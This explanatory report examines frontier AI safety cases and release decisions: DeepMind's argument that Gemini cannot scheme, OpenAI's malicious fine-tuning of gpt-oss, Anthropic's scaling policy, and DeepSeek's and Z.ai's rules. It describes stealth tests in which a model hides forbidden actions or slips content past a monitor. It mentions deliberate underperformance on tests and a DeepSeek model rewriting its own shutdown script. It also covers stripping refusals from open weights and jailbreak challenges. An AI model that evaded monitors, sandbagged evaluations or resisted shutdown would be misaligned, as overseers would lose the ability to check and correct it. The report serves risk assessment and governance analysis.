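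The difference can be large. Suppose we start with even odds that the model lacks awareness, and a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would raise our confidence that the model lacks awareness to 99.95%, but three would raise it only to 89%. These numbers are invented, and the reviewers gave none because they thought them too subjective. A model could also fail for an unrelated reason, such as being bad at using tools. And most of the tests covered a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory or through documents that staff give the model.

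The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests really informative. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and hide the evidence, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitoring program. Gemini did badly on both. Its poor result on a long strategic task was less informative, because weak planning would explain it as well as weak stealth would. A test of whether models could push people towards bad decisions counted slightly against DeepMind's claim, because current models swayed people undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

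Barrett and colleagues also doubted that a model needs such skilled stealth to do severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything. The Knight Capital loss is a weak example because it falls below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe economic harm. A scheming model would still need stealth to make a harmful change look innocent, but it may need to do that only once.

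### Confidence in combined claims

A safety case can fail even if every claim in it is probably true. Suppose the conclusion depends on five independent claims, and the developer is 95% confident of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Real claims are rarely independent. If five claims each have a 5% chance of being false, and they can only be false together, confidence that all five are true is still 95%. If no two can be false together, the doubts add up to 25% and confidence falls to 75%. That is the minimum, because the chance that at least one claim is false is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

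Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both calculations to one claim in the hacking template, that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for switching the model off. The claim has seven components that need a confidence figure. With illustrative figures between 60% and 90%, multiplying gives about 17% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts gives no assurance. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.3%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify figures that high, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

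The arithmetic also penalises thorough work. Each added uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer who states an awkward assumption gets a lower total than one who leaves it unstated. The total is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to deploy.

Separate arguments for the same claim have the opposite effect. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. DeepMind's argument roughly has this form, because either weak stealth or weak awareness would be enough. But the two arguments aren't independent, because both sets of results would be misleading if Gemini had deliberately done badly in the tests.

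### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose testers pick 1,000 prompts at random from the kind users send, and the model gives no dangerous answers. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of this result, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If users send a million prompts a day, the model could still give up to about 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

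If no test produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Testers would therefore need about three billion prompts without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a typical requirement for systems that could cause severe harm. They say no known method can demonstrate it by black-box testing alone, which means watching what a system does without examining how it works.

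The calculation also assumes random prompts. If one prompt in a million gets a dangerous answer, 1,000 random tests have only a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker can search for one.

An inability argument has an advantage here over an argument that the model will refuse, because no clever wording can get a model to explain something it doesn't know how to do. But a failed test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, so the testers must also show that they tried hard enough to bring that ability out. There is no formula for showing this like 3 divided by the number of tests.

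### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They look for hazards, log them, remove the ones they can and reduce the others. Someone then takes responsibility for the remaining risk.

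Frontier AI safety cases mostly begin after training, when the developer tests a finished model and finds nothing too alarming. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. For an AI model, these might include changing the training data or methods to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons. Without a record of such work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

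Barrett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about DeepMind's argument. They wanted evidence that test results would still apply after the model changed, that the model couldn't tamper with its own tests, and that commercial pressure wouldn't weaken human oversight. A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), warns that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that sound coherent whether or not a person has thought them through.

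In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues come closest to answering Feakins and colleagues, although they did not write it as a reply. They argue that traditional safety cases depend on conditions that AI systems don't meet. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a detailed specification, so they can work out in advance how its parts might fail, whereas developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice. Goemans and colleagues defend their template more modestly, calling it a proof of concept and saying that developers already rely on inability arguments without writing them down.

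Lee and colleagues give good reasons why engineers can't apply their methods to AI unchanged, but those reasons don't justify starting the safety case only after training. If abilities are hard to predict, it matters more that developers record what they chose to train on and what they expected. Lee and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case at the design stage and update it as results come in, which is close to what the York group asks for.

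Feakins and colleagues also point out that extreme worst cases are a problem for the way engineers usually assess risk, which is to combine probability with severity. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite, and no amount of protection is enough. British safety regulation deals with this by requiring operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The worst case then affects how much protection an operator must provide, without automatically forbidding the activity.

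### Whether a safety case has changed a deployment

There is no well-known example of a published safety case that stopped or changed the release of a frontier AI model. This is weak evidence about what happens inside companies, because a developer that cancelled a release would have little reason to publish the failed argument.

Even for Gemini 2.5, Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. DeepMind cited the case in the model's official description, which suggests that it played some part in the decision. But in a later version of its safety policy, DeepMind called its approach to misaligned models exploratory. Gemini could have passed the tests, and the documents that Barrett and colleagues examined don't make clear what DeepMind would have done if it had.

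## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, block an abusive user or withdraw the model, but OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can't add protections or revoke access once it has published the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can still publish a closed model's weights later but can't retract weights it has already published. This is one reason waiting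 can have value even when the danger is uncertain.

Developers of earlier open models often estimated the danger by measuring the released version's refusal rate on harmful requests, but an attacker who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scores about 0% because it refuses to answer, while human experts score about 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

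Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the altered version, which everyone else can then use without having that skill. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article from the European think tank CFG, counts hundreds of gpt-oss versions with the refusals removed.

### Retraining the model as an attacker would

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to try to make it as dangerous as possible, then measured what it could do. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test and calls it malicious fine-tuning.

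OpenAI considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect relevant data and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars. It assumed that the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since an attacker who could would have little use for gpt-oss.

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker could push the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to High in the first two. High is a capability threshold at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous at it and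 a little extra training wouldn't change that.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on relevant scientific material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They did not release the altered models.

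| Test | Human score | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge of biology, multiple choice | Strong individual expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | Median expert: 42%; higher expert baseline: 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Strong expert: 36.4% | Below |
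| Professional hacking challenges | None | 3 points below OpenAI o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | 0%, like every model tested |

The team mainly compared tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that doesn't refuse biology questions. Tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. On the multiple-choice test, it scored one point higher than o3 in the study, but o3 scored higher in the model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model, with browsing.

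Extra training hardly improved the hacking results. The original model had never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. An attacker could instead let the model try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being noticed when breaking into a live system.

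OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. This conclusion rested partly on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. The tuned model performed below o3 overall, so the strength of the comparison depends on how far below High o3 was. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the threshold in biology. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had also begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. A fairly small improvement in gpt-oss might have changed the committee's conclusion.

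### One team's search

OpenAI's biology and hacking tests give only lower bounds on what attackers could get out of gpt-oss, because the results come from a search by one team. The model card acknowledges this for the hacking tests, saying the results "likely represent lower bounds", but it describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities".

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their test might have missed something. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers have got better results by dividing work among several copies of a model. They also didn't put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training gpt-oss. Some evidence suggests that putting them back would not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved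 the amount of gpt-oss's training data from several biology-related sources, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable closed model trained without that reduction.

OpenAI's team used the company's own training software and material from biology experts, so most individual attackers would probably do worse. But many people can attack an open model for years, so one of them may well take it past High even if each has only a small chance. If OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could respond to the first success it noticed.

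Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should describe their assumed attacker before testing, using six attributes, including how long the attacker is prepared to work. Wallace and colleagues specified skill, equipment and money, but no time limit. Their threat model also leaves out better-funded organisations. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but an attacker could begin with its model instead of OpenAI's.

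### The risk a release adds

OpenAI also assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which is the risk its release would add to what is already possible with existing tools. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, keeping a new one private protects almost nobody. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI would be unable to intervene once gpt-oss was released.

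The researchers compared tuned gpt-oss with three other open models, R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not tune the rivals. This seems to make the comparison cautious, because it can overstate how much gpt-oss adds to what open models can already do. If tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and an untuned rival scores 56, gpt-oss appears to add 4 points, but it adds nothing if the same tuning would lift the rival to 60. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves, saying that most differences in the set-up favour gpt-oss.

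The argument works only if the team came close to the most anyone could get out of gpt-oss. Both scores are lower bounds, so the measured gap between them can be too high or too low. Suppose a better method would raise gpt-oss to 70 and the rival only to 58. The true gap would then be 12 points, three times the measured one.

On most of the biology tests, at least one open rival came close to gpt-oss, but on TroubleshootingBench both the original and the tuned gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals. Experts wrote that test from procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. It may therefore be the better guide to new problems, although it covers only 52 procedures.

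Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. If a rival with the same score needs many of them, gpt-oss makes that ability available to more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this.

Another difficulty is that the baseline changes as companies release new open models. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better. During the assessment, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. If OpenAI had decided a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

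Judging each release only by the risk it adds can let the total risk grow without any single release appearing responsible. Suppose open models become unacceptably dangerous at a score of 100, and the best one now scores 80. If each new release adds 3 points, the seventh will take the score to 101, and its developer can truthfully say that it added only 3. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did so by testing against its High threshold, which does not change when a competitor releases a model.

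### Which result would have blocked the release

OpenAI has never published a threshold for High capability. METR asked it for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

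The choice of threshold could have changed the verdict. On the multiple-choice biology test, every model beat the strong individual expert (63%), but none beat the expert consensus (80%). The test would therefore have counted against gpt-oss under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

If any single test was decisive, it was most likely ProtocolQA. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. A reviewer suggested leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds, and OpenAI refused because it gave a safety signal that the other tests did not. A score above 54% might therefore have moved gpt-oss into High, but OpenAI has not confirmed such a rule.

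It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done if gpt-oss had reached High. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model, but an attacker can remove an open model's refusals, so it is hard to see how the company could have met that requirement and still published the weights. Wallace and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that developers will probably need new methods if small open models reach High. But they say only that their findings "contributed to our decision" to release, and that their paper does not make the final judgement about risk.

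OpenAI may have had a good idea of how the gpt-oss test would turn out, because it had already applied malicious fine-tuning to o4-mini, which has similar abilities. OpenAI still took the test seriously. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attacker stronger in the area where the model was weakest. According to CFG, OpenAI had also delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing.

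CFG objects that OpenAI made its decision against a changing standard, under its own rules and without external oversight. Outsiders did improve the test, but they had no say over the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The worst-case test probably constrained OpenAI's decision about whether to release gpt-oss, since OpenAI had a threshold, seriously tried to get the model to cross it, and would have struggled to justify a release if the model had crossed it. Nobody outside the company can check this without seeing the threshold.

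### Worst-case tests in 2026

Other developers have since used all or part of the method, but none is known to have cancelled an open-weight release because of the result. The American company Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks. These versions did no better than existing open models. The company considered accessibility as well as test scores and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It had not yet decided what evidence would make it stop a release, and promised to publish "stop conditions" later.

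In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai made the clearest change to a release. Its model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and worked on its safeguards. It then published the weights, after acknowledging that it could no longer control how people modified or used them once they were public.

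A finding about hacking ability therefore changed when and how Z.ai released GLM-5.3. There is no sign that it could have stopped the release, since the company announced the length of the delay at the start. The score came from the model Z.ai itself had built and deliberately trained to find security flaws, not from a simulated attacker.

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It asks developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning, and treats worst-case tuning tests as a necessary step before release. Developers should also compare the model with existing ones, set lower danger thresholds than they would for a closed model, and check periodically whether a series of small increases has added up. They then place the model in one of three zones:

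- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious tuning, and the developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or widens it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

The framework connects results to actions more clearly than OpenAI did in 2025, although it leaves the boundaries between zones to "holistic judgment". Simulated attacks give higher lower bounds on what attackers could do, not "tighter upper bounds" as Tse and colleagues write, so an unsuccessful attack can't prove that a model belongs in the green zone.

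DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published its own rules on 3 December 2026. It will turn off the filters that protect its online service when it tests every model intended for open release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. Switching off filters is still a weaker test than retraining the model, because an attacker can do both.

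刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek sorts models into three tiers for each kind of risk. An L1 model is less capable than the strongest open model, and DeepSeek may publish its weights once it passes the relevant safety tests. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones, and needs further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. An L3 model matches or beats the leading closed models, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

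These tiers depend on what competitors have released. Suppose a new DeepSeek model is slightly better at hacking than any model people can download, which puts it in L2. If a competitor publishes a stronger model the following week, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although an attacker could do as much with it as before.

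## Anthropic's rule of adding safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI has not published the result that would have stopped the release of gpt-oss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more explicit. In September 2023 it issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that tied how well the company had to protect a model to what the model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed within a few months and is broadly similar.

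A capability threshold links what a model can do to the safeguards it requires, and the threshold that has mattered most concerns weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The user in this threat model is roughly someone with an undergraduate science degree.

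Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required defences that could withstand both persistent attempts at misuse and attempts at theft by sophisticated non-state attackers.

### Proving that a model is far enough below the line

Anthropic explained in 2025 that its stronger safeguards applied if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The rule therefore required stronger safeguards even without evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

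Anthropic's rule and a rule that waits for proof of danger lead to different actions only when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, and testing shows that a model's true score is between 40 and 80. A company that waits for proof would keep only the baseline safeguards, while Anthropic would have to add the stronger ones. If the whole range were below 60 or above it, both rules would require the same safeguards.

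Tests for dangerous abilities can miss some of what a model can do, so a company that waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards can avoid them by testing badly. Anthropic's rule reverses the burden of proof. Under it, poor testing should lead the company to add safeguards, because such testing doesn't show that the model is far from the danger threshold.

Anthropic itself decided how far a model had to be from a dangerous capability. The first version of its policy called for a fixed margin, large enough to cover a sixfold scaling-up of the model. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general duty to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough away, because its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

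### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.8-fold limit

Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was far enough below the weapons threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold. It therefore decided to protect its next frontier model under ASL-3 even if it had not established that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to refine them.

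That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one test of it, a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

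*Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, reports that the group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.53 times as much. This was slightly below the limit of acceptable risk, which Anthropic had set at 2.8 times. The group with Opus 4 would have reached that limit by scoring 70%.

The trial was also too small to place the model reliably on either side of the limit. Each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

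Opus 4 also did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and experts who probed it for dangerous knowledge found its behaviour more concerning. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. None of this evidence established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 had done so and might return it to ASL-2 if it had not. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether the company's evaluations supported its decision. They were weak evidence that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic's rule required added safeguards unless the evaluations showed that it was safe enough.

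It is harder to tell whether the result changed what Anthropic did, because the company had already planned the safeguards. The best evidence that testing mattered is Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation. Its ratio in the same trial was 1.70, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 and released the model under the baseline protections. The rule also influenced Anthropic before any model triggered it, because the company built the safeguards expecting that one soon would.

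### What the safeguards covered and what they cost

The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' messages and Claude's responses and block a narrow class of harmful content as it appears. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon.

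The safeguards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once matters much less. In a public challenge using earlier classifiers for chemical weapons, 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours.

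Anthropic did not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak from becoming public. It estimated that an effective, publicly known one would be available on at most 10–20% of days, so someone working for 180 days could have access to one for at most 18 to 36 days. The company relied on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly, and offered up to $26,000 to people who reported them.

More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to them, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. This limit slows theft because the weights are so large. If they took up one terabyte and only one megabyte could leave each second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice.

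Anthropic added these safeguards because it could not rule out a danger, but it decided how strong they had to be based on how likely the threats were and how burdensome the protections would be. In May 2025 it amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. It argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. For misuse by customers, it interpreted the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm, and rejected a stricter reading as disproportionately burdensome.

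Anthropic has published figures for only part of the classifiers' drawbacks. At launch, it said they added "only moderate compute overhead", without giving a number. It did find that retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the share of harmless questions it wrongly blocked in a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most users never ask such questions, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower, but biologists would notice the wrongful blocks. Anthropic let organisations with a legitimate need apply for an exemption.

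### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

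Anthropic acted on the ambiguous evidence, but that evidence did little to persuade anyone else. The company had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to convince governments and competitors to act too. It found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case". In the example of a score between 40 and 80, a company that has promised to act unless it can rule out a score above 60 has to act. A government that has made no such promise will want to know whether the score really is above 60, which the test can't establish.

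Other developers and governments copied some of Anthropic's methods. Developers adopted similar policies, and some added classifiers for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These measures are much less demanding for a company than holding back a model.

Anthropic's other reason for the rewrite was that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It said it had put ASL-3 in place alone and at "reasonable costs", but it cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

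Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table is based on the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
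| Well-funded teams develop new ones | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| AI systems sabotage important work | Report on their abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that they will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Log and monitor development, research better security, test the models' alignment and publish reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious staff and the AI itself |

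Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third dangers, but says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. Many of its plans now appear in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding. The company must still publish a risk report on its models every three to six months.

The largest change is to when Anthropic commits to stop. The earlier policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk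 is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

This partly reverses the burden of proof again. Before 2026, uncertainty about a model obliged Anthropic to do more, but under version 3, uncertainty about competitors can release it from the duty to delay. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

### Whether the rule held only while it was cheap

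The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that outsiders saw the safety levels as a way to bind Anthropic to its promises. The company would have to keep them even if that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. A promise to make a strong argument is much weaker when the company also judges the argument. thezvi also noted that neither commitment to delay covers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safeguards.

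Anthropic replies that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends on amounts that Anthropic doesn't estimate. Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add four. If Anthropic stops and its competitors speed up and add 4.5 points, the total falls from 5 to 4.5. If they add 5.5, the total rises, and stopping has made things worse. A company in a race has an interest in believing that the figure is 5.5.

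The claim that some safeguards are impossible doesn't fully answer the critics either. Anthropic could always have kept its original promise by not training or deploying the model, but it was unwilling to accept the consequences, which might have been ruinous for the company and perhaps bad for the world.

The critics' reading therefore fits the evidence fairly well. Anthropic added and paid for classifiers and security controls when it could not rule out a danger in May 2025, but it changed the rule when it foresaw that similar uncertainty might require it to stop. In its favour, it made the change openly and before reaching the higher levels, and it kept the ASL-3 protections. It has also met some non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which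 it had aimed to make at least as good as all its outside testers combined.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit. It also gave the power to request outside reviews to the trust that helps oversee the company. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The July revision, version 3.4, narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, which had proved hard to define.

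A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also cross it if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, or two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if the resources behind AI, counting both computing power and better algorithms, normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold. Under version 3.4, a steady rate of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

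In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

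On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. This was a cautious reading of the evidence, much as in May 2025, but the threshold no longer required the company to stop if its safeguards fell short. It required the monitoring, research and reporting in the last row of the table. Zinner quotes the company as still "evaluating the implications".

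Anthropic then did more than the threshold required. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, a delay that could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). If a company finished a model every 60 days and used each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait would cut its yearly output of models by about a fifth.

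These steps are evidence that Anthropic also accepts demanding precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented them as voluntary first steps towards rules that he wants legislators to adopt for every frontier developer. Version 3.4 of the policy does not specify how long the pause would last or what finding would end it.

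## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: limiting release over hacking ability

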